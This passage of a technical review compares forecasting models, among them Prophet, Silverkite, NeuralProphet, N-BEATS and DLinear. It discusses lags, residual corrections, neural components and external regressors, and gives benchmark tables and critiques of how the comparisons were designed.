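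Beyond the first step, some lagged values are not yet known. On Monday evening, for example, a forecast for Wednesday may need Tuesday's sales. Silverkite forecasts Tuesday first, uses the result in place of Tuesday's sales, and continues one day at a time. Repeating this can make the simulated values drift to implausible levels, but the ridge penalty reduces that risk.

The other solution is to use only lags at least as long as the horizon. Hosseini, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A flexible forecasting model for production systems*, an earlier description of Silverkite, give the default inputs for forecasting 24 hours of hourly data:

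- the values 24, 25 and 26 hours before the hour being forecast
- the average for the same hour one, two and three weeks before
- the average of the seven days that end 24 hours before
- the average of the seven days before those

All these values are available at the forecast origin, so the forecast needs no simulation and is faster to compute. But the forecast for the next hour then doesn't use the latest 23 hours. If the hourly residual is AR(1) with φ = 0.9, using the value from 24 hours earlier reduces the RMSE by only 0.3%, whereas using the latest hour would reduce it by 56%.

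Even these old values can be useful. On hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., adding the autoregression part reduced Silverkite's RMSE by 17%, from 123.0 rentals to 102.3. The test covered 20 forecasts of 24 hours each, two weeks apart. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, this result is better evidence about lags than a comparison between Silverkite and Prophet. The gain came from values at least a day old, so the calendar components had probably missed some slower changes in demand.

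### Silverkite against Prophet by horizon

In the 2021 paper, Hosseini and colleagues also compared Silverkite with Prophet and automated ARIMA on three daily series: views of a Wikipedia page about the football player Peyton Manning, temperatures in Australia, and fine-particle pollution in Beijing. They used each model's standard settings and made forecasts from 16 origins per series, 25 days apart. The table shows the average MAPE in percent.

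| Horizon | Silverkite | Prophet | Automated ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40.97 | 64.78 | 41.83 |
| 7 days | 53.52 | 56.98 | 55.82 |

Both models with lags were far more accurate than Prophet at one day, and the three were close over a week. This agrees with the derivation, but the figures are noisy. Prophet's error should be about the same at both horizons, but it is eight points higher at one day, the easier horizon. Each one-day result uses only 16 forecasts per series, and pollution values near zero inflate the MAPE. The 24-point gap at one day is probably real, but the gaps of two or three points over a week are weak evidence of which model is better.

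The 2022 paper has a much larger test, which uses MASE instead. Hosseini and colleagues made forecasts from 365 origins for each daily series, 24 for each monthly series and between 180 and 2,190 for each hourly series. They divided the errors by the seasonal naive forecast's error on the training data, using a cycle of 24 hours for hourly series, 7 days for daily series and 12 months for monthly series. Each result is the average over all steps up to the horizon. SARIMA is ARIMA with optional seasonal terms. The last column is Silverkite's error divided by Prophet's.

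| Series | Horizon | Silverkite | Prophet | SARIMA | Silverkite / Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1 hour | 0.732 | 1.760 | 1.397 | 0.42 |
| | 24 hours | 0.854 | 1.721 | 3.794 | 0.50 |
| Wind power | 1 hour | 0.220 | 0.569 | 0.211 | 0.39 |
| | 24 hours | 0.742 | 0.706 | 0.626 | 1.05 |
| Electricity use | 1 hour | 0.820 | 3.168 | 1.323 | 0.26 |
| | 24 hours | 1.030 | 3.403 | 6.738 | 0.30 |
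| Road traffic, hourly | 1 hour | 1.191 | 2.689 | 1.779 | 0.44 |
| | 24 hours | 1.153 | 2.306 | 2.558 | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia views | 1 day | 0.646 | 0.826 | 0.709 | 0.78 |
| | 7 days | 0.810 | 0.827 | 0.884 | 0.98 |
| | 30 days | 0.792 | 0.842 | 1.116 | 0.94 |
| Bicycle rentals | 1 day | 0.843 | 1.002 | 0.927 | 0.84 |
| | 7 days | 0.964 | 1.010 | 1.031 | 0.95 |
| | 30 days | 1.006 | 1.029 | 1.166 | 0.98 |
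| Road traffic, daily | 1 day | 0.712 | 0.840 | 1.921 | 0.85 |
| | 7 days | 0.798 | 0.847 | 2.244 | 0.94 |
| | 30 days | 0.814 | 0.874 | 2.354 | 0.93 |
| Bitcoin transactions | 1 day | 1.557 | 3.438 | 1.876 | 0.45 |
| | 7 days | 1.816 | 3.470 | 1.902 | 0.52 |
| | 30 days | 2.392 | 3.554 | 2.184 | 0.67 |
| Sunspots | 1 month | 0.088 | 1.497 | 0.114 | 0.06 |
| | 12 months | 0.219 | 1.572 | 0.397 | 0.14 |
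| Supply of houses | 1 month | 0.577 | 1.080 | 0.492 | 0.53 |
| | 12 months | 0.939 | 1.012 | 1.050 | 0.93 |

Prophet's error barely changes with the horizon on most of these series, as the derivation predicts for a calendar-only model. On bicycle rentals it is 1.002 at one day and 1.029 over 30 days. Silverkite's error usually grows with the horizon as the recent values become less relevant.

The three daily series with strong human routines (page views, rentals and traffic) are the best case for Prophet. Silverkite's lead over Prophet on these series is 15–22% at one day but only 2–6% over a week. The AR(1) formula accounts for most of this change. With φ chosen to match each one-day ratio, the formula predicts ratios of 0.95 to 0.97 over the week, close to the actual 0.94 to 0.98. Prophet had lower errors than SARIMA on all three series over a week, although it had higher errors at one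 day on two of them.

Lags explain the hourly electricity results less well. A φ of about 0.97 matches the one-hour ratio of 0.26, but it implies a ratio of 0.71 over 24 hours. The actual ratio is 0.30, so Prophet's calendar pattern was probably poor. By default, Prophet adds one daily curve to one weekly curve, which gives every day the same hourly shape. Silverkite can fit different hourly shapes to weekdays and weekends and let the seasonal pattern change at detected dates.

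On wind power, Silverkite's error was 61% below Prophet's at one hour but 5% above it over 24 hours. If the 2022 test used the same default inputs as the earlier version, a likely reason is that Silverkite excludes lags shorter than the horizon. Values from the last few hours are the most useful for wind, and SARIMA, which used them, did best over 24 hours.

LinkedIn built Silverkite, chose the series and ran the tests. The bicycle data also served as a worked example during development. Silverkite had the lowest error in 20 of the 24 rows, but both rivals ran on near-default settings. SARIMA's MASE of 6.738 on electricity suggests that its automatic settings missed the daily cycle. Hosseini and colleagues also report that Silverkite's error was 75% lower than Prophet's on LinkedIn's revenue figures, which outsiders cannot check. The size of Silverkite's lead is therefore less trustworthy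 than its decline at longer horizons, which the choice of settings does less to explain.

### Weekly food prices

*Comparing Prophet and Deep Learning to ARIMA in Forecasting Wholesale Food Prices* (Menculini, Marini and colleagues, 2021) is an older comparison that includes neural networks. It forecasts the average prices of three products one week ahead for an Italian wholesaler. The models were trained and tuned on data from 2013 to 2018 and tested on the 62 weeks up to March 2020. The two networks were an LSTM and a CNN-LSTM. The CNN-LSTM first passes the data through convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the series to pick out local patterns. The errors below are RMSEs in euros.

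| Model | Rice | Gorgonzola | Ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.0758 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Prophet | 0.0812 | 0.220 | 0.350 |
| LSTM | 0.0617 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.0613 | 0.162 | 0.200 |

Prophet came last on every product, with an RMSE 7%, 27% and 63% above ARIMA's. It did worse than the neural networks even though Menculini and colleagues refitted it every week on all the prices so far, including those from earlier test weeks, and trained each network only once, before the test. On ham, its error was larger than the standard deviation of the price over the whole record, which was €0.26.

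The behaviour of the prices explains most of this. A statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that the logarithm of each price contains a random walk, and the week-to-week changes passed a test for stationarity. For such a series, last week's price is a good starting point for this week's forecast. ARIMA and the networks all forecast the change from a recent price. Prophet had to fit a smooth trend through years of prices and extend it. For rice and ham, tuning chose a trend prior of 0.5, ten times the default. That was probably an attempt to follow the price closely without lags, and it was not enough. (A plain naive forecast would have been a useful benchmark here, but the paper has none.)

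The networks also had information that Prophet and ARIMA lacked. Their nine inputs included the quantity sold, the number of customers, the number of orders on special offer and the wholesaler's own cost. They were also tuned more, with 54 configurations of the LSTM and thousands of the CNN-LSTM, compared with at most five of ARIMA. The CNN-LSTM search took about 20 hours per product on a graphics card. Yet ARIMA was slightly more accurate than the LSTM on gorgonzola and ham, and within 8% of the CNN-LSTM on both. With 62 test weeks, gaps of that size could be chance. Prophet's large deficit on ham is harder to attribute to chance. ARIMA avoided it using past prices alone, so Prophet's lack of lags is a better explanation than its lack of a neural network.

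### Correcting Prophet's residuals

A user can keep Prophet and add the missing memory afterwards. Moehle, Busseti and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Energy Management*, describe the method for a calendar baseline made of Fourier terms, and it works the same way for Prophet:

1. Fit the calendar model and subtract its fitted values from the data to get the residuals.
2. For each horizon h, regress the residual h steps ahead on the latest M residuals.
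3. Add the predicted residual to the calendar forecast.

The result is still a sum of readable parts. Estimating the baseline and the lags together gives a very similar forecast, but Moehle and colleagues prefer two stages because they are easier to interpret. NeuralProphet, a later relative of Prophet, gains accuracy at the first few steps from its own lag component.

Moehle and colleagues warn against fitting only a one-step model and applying it repeatedly, which they say gives far worse forecasts, though they present no figures. For a true AR(1) residual, this gives the same forecasts as fitting a separate regression for each step ahead, because applying φ h times gives φ^h. Separate regressions help when the one-step model is wrong, but they need many more weights. In their wind-power example, forecasting the next 24 hours from the past 24 hours of five-minute data takes about 83,000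 weights.

For the series that jumped from 100 to 110 ten days before the origin, Prophet's forecast was about 102.5. The latest residual is 7.5, and a correction with φ = 0.9 raises the next day's forecast to about 109. By day seven the correction has shrunk to 3.6, and the forecast falls to about 106. An autoregression assumes that the residual fades, so it corrects the first few steps well but only partly accounts for a permanent change.

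A running average of past errors does not fade in this way. Gondal, Qudous and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality*, tested such a correction on hourly estimates of fine-particle pollution in Beijing. They fitted Prophet once and made 23 weekly forecasts of 168 hours each in the first half of 2025. After each week, they updated a single correction:

new correction = 0.3 × last week's average error + 0.7 × old correction

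The next week's forecast was Prophet's output plus this number. All errors below are MAEs in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Model | Fitted once | Fitted once, with correction | Refitted weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 43.93 | 37.69 | 38.72 |
| SARIMAX | 30.48 | 29.94 | 30.43 |

The correction cut Prophet's error by 14%, about as much as refitting it every week did. Refitting took about 24 seconds each time, while the arithmetic for all 23 corrections took about 0.002 seconds. SARIMAX, which is SARIMA with external variables, gained almost nothing from the correction because it already responds to recent values. It remained about 20% more accurate than the corrected Prophet.

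This experiment tests a simpler correction than an autoregression on the residuals. The correction is the same for all 168 hours, so it can fix a level that has been wrong for weeks but not a surplus that began this morning. The models also received the actual future concentrations of four gases, including carbon monoxide, which a real forecaster would not have. Without the gases or any correction, Prophet forecast from the calendar alone. Its error was 134.07, which was worse, even over a whole week, than the 125.74 from repeating the last observed value. SARIMAX's error was 115.24.

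Fitting a second model to the residuals can also make forecasts worse. *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting* (2025), a study of Copenhagen Airport, combines SARIMAX with an LSTM trained on its residuals and warns that the combined forecast may be worse if those residuals are pure noise. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (Lian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured such a loss when forecasting the volatility of financial assets. Adding an LSTM trained on the residuals of a linear model of past volatility raised the average mean squared error from 0.3049 to 0.3594, and accuracy fell on every asset. An LSTM trained directly on the original series had the lowest error, 0.2649. A second model is more likely to help Prophet when its residuals are strongly correlated, because Prophet uses no recent values, but a regression on a few lags is a safer choice than a network.

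## Hidden layers: what neural parts add to an additive model

In a linear regression on lags, each past value has a proportional effect on the forecast. If selling 8 extra cakes on Monday adds 4 to Tuesday's forecast, selling 80 extra adds 40, even if all 80 were a one-off wedding order. A neural network can learn an effect that levels off, or one that depends on several lags together. *NeuralProphet* (2021), by Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues, presents a successor to Prophet whose additive model can use either a linear regression or a neural network for the lags, so the two can be compared while the rest of the model stays the same.

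### Six components

NeuralProphet's forecast is the sum

ŷ(t) = T(t) + S(t) + E(t) + F(t) + A(t) + L(t)

| Component | Input | Form |
|---|---|---|
| T, trend | Date | Straight lines that meet at changepoints, with none in the last 15% of the training data by default |
| S, seasonality | Date | Fourier terms, by default of order 6 for the yearly cycle, 3 for the weekly and 6 for the daily |
| E, events and holidays | Listed dates | One effect per event |
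| F, future regressors | External variables with known future values | One weight per variable |
| A, autoregression | The latest p values of the series | Linear layer or neural network |
| L, lagged regressors | The latest p values of each external variable | A separate linear layer or network per variable |

The first four components work much as they do in Prophet. By default, NeuralProphet includes only the trend and seasonality, so it is a calendar-only model until the user adds lags. With lags, it forecasts all h steps at once. Each component produces one value for each step, and the model sums the components' values at that step.

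### From p lags to h forecasts

In its default form, the autoregression component is a single linear layer. Its contribution to the forecast i steps ahead is

A(i) = w(i,1)·x₁ + w(i,2)·x₂ + … + w(i,p)·x_p

where x₁ is the latest value, x₂ the one before it, and so on. The weights form a table with h rows and p columns. Suppose the bakery uses seven lags to forecast three days from Monday evening, which takes 21 weights. The weight w(1,7) connects last Tuesday's sales to this Tuesday's forecast. If it is 0.3, each extra cake sold last Tuesday adds 0.3 cakes to the forecast.

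The layer is equivalent to h separate linear autoregressions, one for each step ahead. Its inputs are the recorded values, not the residuals from the calendar components, so the weekly curve changes meaning once the model includes lags, as it does in Silverkite.

The neural version puts one or more hidden layers between the lags and the forecasts. A hidden layer computes several weighted sums of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. With one hidden layer,

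a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), and A = W₂a

where x is the list of lags, a is the hidden layer's output, and training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁. Two hidden units are enough to handle the wedding order:

A = 0.5·ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − 20)

If the bakery sold 16 cakes yesterday, those sales add 8 to today's forecast. If it sold 40, they add 20 − 10 = 10, the same as if it had sold 20. A linear weight of 0.5 would add 20 for sales of 40.

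This flexibility makes the component harder to interpret. A user can still plot its total contribution to each forecast, but no single weight gives the effect of last Tuesday on this Tuesday. Triebe and colleagues suggest summing the absolute first-layer weights for each lag, which gives only a rough measure of that lag's importance across all forecasts.

The additive form also limits what the network can learn, because its only inputs are lags. Suppose a Friday surplus usually continues into Saturday, while a Sunday surplus disappears by Monday. The network could learn this only if the pattern of recent sales indicated the day of the week.

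### Sparsity and training

Choosing the number of lags is difficult, so Triebe and colleagues suggest starting with too many and penalising the weights. For n weights θ, the default penalty on the lag weights is

(1/n)·Σ ln(1/(3e) + |θᵢ|) + ln 3 + 1

The constants make the penalty zero when all the weights are zero. Raising a single weight from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.60 to the penalty, while raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 adds only 0.09, so the penalty pushes small weights towards zero and has little effect on large ones. In an hourly model with 100 lags, most of the remaining weight might fall on lags 1, 2, 3, 24, 48 and 72, which an analyst can interpret as the last few hours and the same hour on previous days. With hidden layers, the penalty applies to the first layer's weights.

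NeuralProphet fits all its components together by gradient descent. Starting from random weights, it takes a small batch of training examples, calculates how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It makes many passes through the training set this way. For 10,000 observations, it defaults to batches of 64 and about 100 passes. It also chooses the learning rate, which sets the size of each move, by trying a range of rates and picking the one at which the error falls fastest. The sparsity penalty starts halfway through training and grows steadily.

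Two runs on the same data can produce different forecasts because training starts from random values. Gradient descent can train almost any component a developer might add, including a neural network, whereas Prophet's L-BFGS algorithm is efficient only for Prophet's fixed set of components.

### The 2021 benchmark

Triebe and colleagues compared NeuralProphet with Prophet on 16 series, ranging in length from 144 months of airline passengers to about 493,000 minutes of solar power. Six series concern energy, five the environment, three human activity and two economics. They included all four of Prophet's demonstration series so that the selection would not favour NeuralProphet.

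Each series provided five overlapping tests, or folds. In the first fold, the models trained on the first 70% of the data and forecast the next 10%. The training period then grew by 5% of the series each time, so in the last fold the models trained on the first 90% and forecast the final 10%. Nobody tuned the models, because the aim was to measure the accuracy a non-expert could expect. The table gives the average MASE.

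| Model | Whole fold | 1 step | 3 steps | 15 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 8.54 | – | – | – | – |
| NeuralProphet, no lags | 8.49 | – | – | – | – |
| NeuralProphet, 1 lag | – | 0.83 | – | – | – |
| NeuralProphet, 12 lags | – | 0.69 | 1.16 | – | – |
| NeuralProphet, 30 lags | – | 0.62 | 0.99 | 2.07 | – |
| NeuralProphet, 120 lags | – | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.97 | 3.77 |

Without lags, NeuralProphet was about as accurate as Prophet, so gradient descent alone did not improve accuracy. Triebe and colleagues claim that with lags, NeuralProphet's forecasts improve on Prophet's by 55 to 92 percent, which matches the reductions from 8.54 to 3.77 and to 0.62.

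The comparison greatly overstates the advantage of the models with lags at a given horizon. The models without lags forecast each test fold in one go, from the end of the training data. The models with lags forecast one step at a time and received each new observation before the next forecast. On the daily sunspot series, where a fold lasts about 20 years, Prophet had to extend its trend over the whole fold, while NeuralProphet with lags had to forecast only the next day from the latest counts.

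MASE also makes the whole-fold errors look worse than they are, because it divides by the error of a one-step naive forecast, which is tiny for data recorded every minute. A naive forecast of values months ahead would also have a MASE far above 1 on many of these series.

A fairer test would refit Prophet regularly and score both models one step ahead. NeuralProphet would probably still win, but by less than 92%, since Silverkite's one-step lead over Prophet was smaller than that on nearly every series.

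### Linear lags against hidden layers

The benchmark is more useful for comparing the linear and neural versions of the lag component, since both received the same updates. Triebe and colleagues tried three networks, with one hidden layer of 32 units, two layers of 24 and four layers of 16. The table compares the linear layer with whichever network had the lowest error in each case. Figures after ± are reported standard deviations.

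| Lags | Horizon | Linear MASE | Best network's MASE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 step | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.07 | −5% |
| 30 | 3 steps | 0.99 ± 0.12 | 0.91 ± 0.13 | −8% |
| 30 | 15 steps | 2.07 ± 0.30 | 1.88 ± 0.23 | −9% |
| 120 | 1 step | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.63 ± 0.11 | +2% |
| 120 | 3 steps | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.90 ± 0.12 | −4% |
| 120 | 15 steps | 1.97 ± 0.29 | 1.81 ± 0.22 | −8% |
| 120 | 60 steps | 3.77 ± 0.81 | 3.03 ± 0.47 | −20% |

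In one-step forecasts, lags matter much more than hidden layers. Going from one lag to 30 reduced the linear model's error by 25%, from 0.83 to 0.62, and the best network reduced it by another 5%. In every row, the difference between the linear layer and the network is smaller than the linear model's standard deviation. The two may still differ in accuracy, because both were tested on the same series and their errors are probably correlated. A paired test could detect a smaller difference, but Triebe and colleagues do not report one.

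Choosing the best of three networks by test score also biases the comparison in favor of the neural models. With 120 lags, all three networks were less accurate than the linear layer at forecasting one step ahead.

Part of the 5% at 30 lags may also come from the choice of series. The linear figures are the same as in the main benchmark, which included two monthly series, while the network figures leave out those series because they were too short. All the 120-lag figures leave out the monthly series, so that comparison is cleaner, and it shows no benefit from hidden layers for one-step forecasts.

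The 20% gain at 60 steps is the largest, but it may not come from the network's ability to learn curved effects. The linear layer needs 120 × 60 = 7,200 weights to connect 120 lags to 60 forecasts. All three networks need fewer because they pass the lags through a narrow hidden layer. The network with the lowest error, which has four layers of 16 units, has about 3,650. Having fewer weights to estimate may have reduced its error by itself. The networks also used a fixed learning rate of 0.001, while the linear model's was chosen automatically. Comparing the network with a linear model that has the same narrow middle layer and learning rate would show how much the ReLU steps contributed.

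Sixty steps is also longer than a short horizon for most of these series, since it covers two and a half days of hourly data or two months of daily data. The averages combine these with series recorded every minute, for which 60 steps is only an hour.

### Where Prophet came closest

The results differ greatly between subjects. "Linear" and "network" below refer to models with 120 lags, and the network has four layers of 16 units.

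| Model and horizon | Human activity | Economic | Environment | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, whole fold | 1.11 | 4.25 | 9.27 | 11.13 |
| Linear, 1 step | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Network, 1 step | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Linear, 15 steps | 0.93 | 1.30 | 2.45 | 2.04 |
| Network, 15 steps | 0.88 | 1.18 | 2.40 | 1.85 |
| Linear, 60 steps | 1.38 | 1.70 | 5.14 | 3.78 |
| Network, 60 steps | 1.05 | 1.52 | 3.75 | 3.34 |

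On the human-activity series, Prophet's error over an entire fold (1.11) was lower than the linear model's error over 60 steps (1.38). Prophet had the harder task, because the folds lasted up to two years. Triebe and colleagues explain that these series are strongly seasonal and that the influence of recent values fades quickly.

However, the sample is very small. Prophet's figure covers airline passengers, views of Peyton Manning's Wikipedia page, and births. The figure for the models with 120 lags leaves out the airline passengers, so it covers only two series. The economic column likewise compares two series with one.

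If recent values are merely unhelpful at 60 steps, a perfectly estimated lag model would give them zero weight and match Prophet. The linear model's higher error probably comes from estimating 7,200 weights on too little data. The page-view series had only 2,000 to 2,600 training days, which provide less information than the same number of independent examples would. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), a survey of small forecasting models, notes that training examples taken one step apart overlap almost completely. With 120 lags and 60 forecasts, two neighbouring examples share 179 of their 180 values.

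Lags clearly improved next-day forecasts, even for human activity. A linear model with 30 lags, which covered all three series, had a MASE of 0.62 at one step and 0.89 over 15 steps. These are 44% and 20% below Prophet's whole-fold error, though the comparison is unfair to Prophet in the same way as before.

### Independent tests

Gondal and colleagues tested NeuralProphet in their Beijing pollution study, using the latest 168 hours as lags and training it from three random starts. With weekly refitting, its MAE averaged 39.6 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 38.7 for Prophet and 30.4 for SARIMAX.

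NeuralProphet was no more accurate than Prophet, even though only NeuralProphet used recent values. The week-long horizon can explain only part of this, since SARIMAX also used recent values and had a much lower error over the same week. Estimation is a likely cause here too, because even a linear layer from 168 lags to 168 forecasts has 28,224 weights to estimate.

NeuralProphet's error depended heavily on its random start. When Gondal and colleagues trained it only once, its error averaged 46.9 across the three starts, with a standard deviation of 10.4, more than three times the gap between that average and Prophet's 43.9. A comparison that trains a neural model from a single start could therefore rank it above or below Prophet by chance.

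Döring, Grumbach and Reusch (2024), in *Optimizing Sales Forecasts Through Automated Integration of Market Indicators*, compared NeuralProphet with SARIMAX on three monthly product series from a German maker of cleaning supplies. Both models could use economic indicators, and neither was significantly more accurate. Döring and colleagues kept NeuralProphet's default linear layer because they wanted a method practitioners could apply. With monthly data since 2016 and only three products, a moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

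NeuralProphet did better on monthly visits to a Serbian cave between 2010 and 2023. In *Neural Network Modeling for Forecasting Tourism Demand in Stopića Cave*, Bajić, Antić and colleagues (2024) got their most accurate forecasts from a version with a growing trend, a seasonal cycle, a shallow network and Google search data. It beat ARIMA and support vector regression, which ignores errors below a chosen size during fitting. Because this version combined several features, the result does not show that the hidden layer was responsible. Bajić and colleagues feared overfitting on 168 months of data, so they left out boosted decision trees, which build a forecast from many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones.

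Two tests compare Prophet itself with neural networks on day-ahead electricity forecasts. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) covers 57 days of electricity use in a university building. The table shows how much each model's average daily MAE exceeded that of XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program.

| Model | Extra error, kWh | 95% interval |
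|---|---|---|
| Better Prophet version | 2.46 | 0.42 to 4.62 |
| Ridge regression | 4.73 | 2.84 to 6.67 |
| Better LSTM version | 7.62 | 3.43 to 11.90 |
| Basic Prophet | 7.76 | 4.26 to 10.96 |
| Basic LSTM | 8.39 | 3.53 to 13.46 |
| Better seasonal naive forecast | 12.82 | 8.42 to 17.74 |

The better Prophet version was about 5 kWh closer to XGBoost than the better LSTM was. The intervals overlap slightly and are for each model's difference from XGBoost, so they do not directly test Prophet against the LSTM. Still, Prophet was at least competitive with the LSTM on this building, though XGBoost beat both.

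*Fourier-Enhanced Recurrent Neural Networks for Electrical Load Time Series Downscaling* (2025) compares a different recurrent network with Prophet on 24-hour forecasts of hourly load in four American service territories. A simple recurrent network was about as accurate as Prophet with an added linear correction, but adding Fourier terms to the network's inputs gave it the lowest average error of all the models compared. The seasonal inputs that additive models use can therefore improve a neural model too, and a comparison is fairer when both have them.

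### N-BEATS: additive outputs from a deep network

NeuralProphet adds a small network to an additive model. N-BEATS starts with a deep network and makes its output additive. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *N-BEATS*, built it from blocks that work in sequence:

1. A block takes a stretch of recent history, between two and seven times as long as the horizon, and passes it through four hidden layers.
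2. The layers produce two sets of coefficients. One set describes the history and the other describes the forecast.
3. Each set multiplies a group of basic shapes, which the model adds up to form a curve.
4. The model subtracts the curve for the history from the input, and the next block works on the remainder.
5. The final forecast is the sum of the forecasts from all the blocks.

In the generic version, training determines the basic shapes, which have no clear meaning. In the interpretable version, the first three blocks can produce only a low-degree polynomial, which serves as the trend. The next three can produce only sums of sines and cosines, which serve as the seasonal pattern. A user can plot the trend and seasonal pattern separately.

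Oreshkin and colleagues tested both versions on data from three forecasting competitions. The largest, M4, has 100,000 series. M4's metric, the overall weighted average (OWA), combines MASE with a symmetric percentage error and equals 1 for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Lower scores are better throughout the table.

| Data | Measure | Generic | Interpretable | Best earlier method listed |
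|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, all series | OWA | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| M4, weekly, daily and hourly | OWA | 0.822 | 0.849 | 0.914 |
| M3 | Symmetric MAPE | 12.47 | 12.43 | 12.71 |
| Tourism | MAPE | 18.47 | 18.97 | 19.35 |

Overall, the interpretable version was almost exactly as accurate as the generic one. But 95% of the M4 series are yearly, quarterly or monthly. On the 5,000 weekly, daily and hourly series, which are closer to the usual short-horizon problem, the interpretable version's OWA was about 3% higher.

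The restriction to readable shapes still leaves the forecast flexible. For a 14-day forecast, the sines and cosines supply 13 independent shapes, so the seasonal part can follow nearly any path. This helps explain why accuracy barely changed. The labels "trend" and "seasonality" describe only the output, and the hidden layers that turn history into coefficients remain as hard to interpret as those in any other network. The published scores also come from the median forecast of 180 networks. The median of sums generally differs from the sum of the median parts, so the combined forecast no longer divides exactly into a trend and a seasonal pattern.

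N-BEATS is therefore evidence that a network can produce an additive forecast with little loss of accuracy, but not that an ordinary regression could match the network. On M4, the best purely statistical entry had an OWA of 0.861, 8% higher than that of interpretable N-BEATS.

Later results for this family of models are mixed. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) reports that N-BEATS performed better in ablation experiments when its blocks produced forecast values directly, without trend and seasonal shapes. N-HiTS, a successor that combines forecasts made at several time scales, had the best average accuracy in *ModelRadar* (2025), but automated exponential smoothing came second, and the difference between them was too small to matter in practice on a substantial share of series.

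On online marketplace data, *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) reports an average MASE of 0.929 for a global N-HiTS model, 0.988 for an exponentially weighted average and 1.035 for automated exponential smoothing. In *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025), boosted trees were more accurate than both N-BEATS and N-HiTS in most scenarios. A modern neural network is therefore not necessarily the strongest competitor to an additive model, and a test that omits boosted trees may set too low a standard.

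### DLinear: two linear layers against transformers

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, asked whether transformers needed their complexity. Their model, DLinear, calculates a moving average over 25 steps and treats it as the trend. It then applies one linear layer to the trend and another to the remainder, and adds the results:

forecast = W₁·(moving average) + W₂·(history − moving average)

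Every operation in DLinear is linear, so a single linear layer could produce the same forecasts. Splitting the history changes how the model learns its weights, but not which patterns it can represent. DLinear is in effect NeuralProphet's linear lag component without the calendar terms, with the same weights used for every series in a dataset.

Zeng and colleagues compared DLinear and two similar linear models with five transformers on nine datasets. At least one linear model usually had a mean squared error 20–50% lower than the best transformer's. For 96-hour forecasts on standardised data, DLinear's error was 0.140 for electricity use and 0.410 for road traffic, compared with 0.193 and 0.587 for FEDformer, the strongest transformer overall.

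The linear models had an advantage because they received 336 past steps, while the transformers received only 96. For hourly data, 336 steps cover two weeks, while 96 cover only four days and leave out the same hour a week earlier. Zeng and colleagues chose 96 because the transformers did not improve with longer histories. They also ran a plain linear model with 96 past steps on ETTh1, a set of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer. Its error for the next 96 hours was 0.400, slightly worse than FEDformer's 0.376.

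Most of these horizons are long, up to 720 steps. The 96-step horizon on ETTm1 is an exception. That dataset contains similar measurements taken every 15 minutes, so 96 steps cover one day. At that horizon, DLinear's error was 0.299, 21% below FEDformer's 0.379.

Newer neural models have overtaken DLinear at long horizons. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) trained DLinear and three newer models with the same data pipeline: PatchTST, a transformer that groups neighbouring values into patches; iTransformer, which applies attention across variables; and TimesNet, which uses convolutions. The table shows their mean squared errors.

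| Data and horizon | DLinear | PatchTST | TimesNet | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1, 1 day | 0.343 | 0.333 | 0.328 | 0.344 |
| ETTm1, 2 days | 0.387 | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| ETTh1, 4 days | 0.389 | 0.382 | 0.397 | 0.394 |
| ETTh1, 30 days | 0.541 | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.486 |

One day ahead, DLinear's mean squared error was 4% higher than the best network's, or about 2% higher in RMSE. At 30 days, its mean squared error was 11% higher. On these data, a purely linear function of recent values was nearly as accurate as a modern network at the shorter horizons.

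DLinear falls further behind on some datasets. *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares MAEs, some copied from earlier papers. One day ahead on ETTm1, DLinear tied with PatchTST at 0.374, while TimeMixer, another neural model, reached 0.357. Four days ahead on ETTh2, which comes from a second electricity transformer, DLinear's error was 0.394, compared with 0.341 for TimeMixer and 0.355 for PatchTST.

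## External regressors: when extra variables help

A bakery may sell more cakes on warm days, but the calendar and last week's sales won't show that tomorrow will be unusually hot. A forecaster can supply the temperature as an external regressor, which is an input other than the date and the series itself. Other common examples are prices, advertising and rainfall.

### Known-future and lagged regressors

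A known-future regressor has a value for the day being forecast. Either someone controls it, like a planned discount, or someone has forecast it, like tomorrow's temperature. It enters an additive model as one more term:

forecast for t + h = trend + seasonality + holidays + b·x(t + h)

If the slope b is 2 cakes per degree, a day that is 3 degrees warmer adds 6 cakes. According to the manual for its R version, Prophet can also make the term multiplicative, so that its effect is b·x times the trend. A discount with a coefficient of 0.25 then adds 3 cakes when the trend is 12 and 5 when it is 20.

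A lagged regressor supplies only values up to the forecast origin t, so its term is w₁·x(t) + w₂·x(t − 1) + …, with a separate set of weights for each step ahead. This suits a variable such as visits to the bakery's website, which may rise before sales do but aren't known for next week. Prophet accepts only regressors whose future values are known, while NeuralProphet also accepts lagged ones.

Whether a variable can serve as a known-future regressor can depend on the forecast horizon. Suppose customers order wedding cakes at least a week in advance. For any date up to seven days ahead, the number of orders placed seven days earlier is already on record, so an analyst can shift the column of orders by seven days and give it to Prophet as a regressor.

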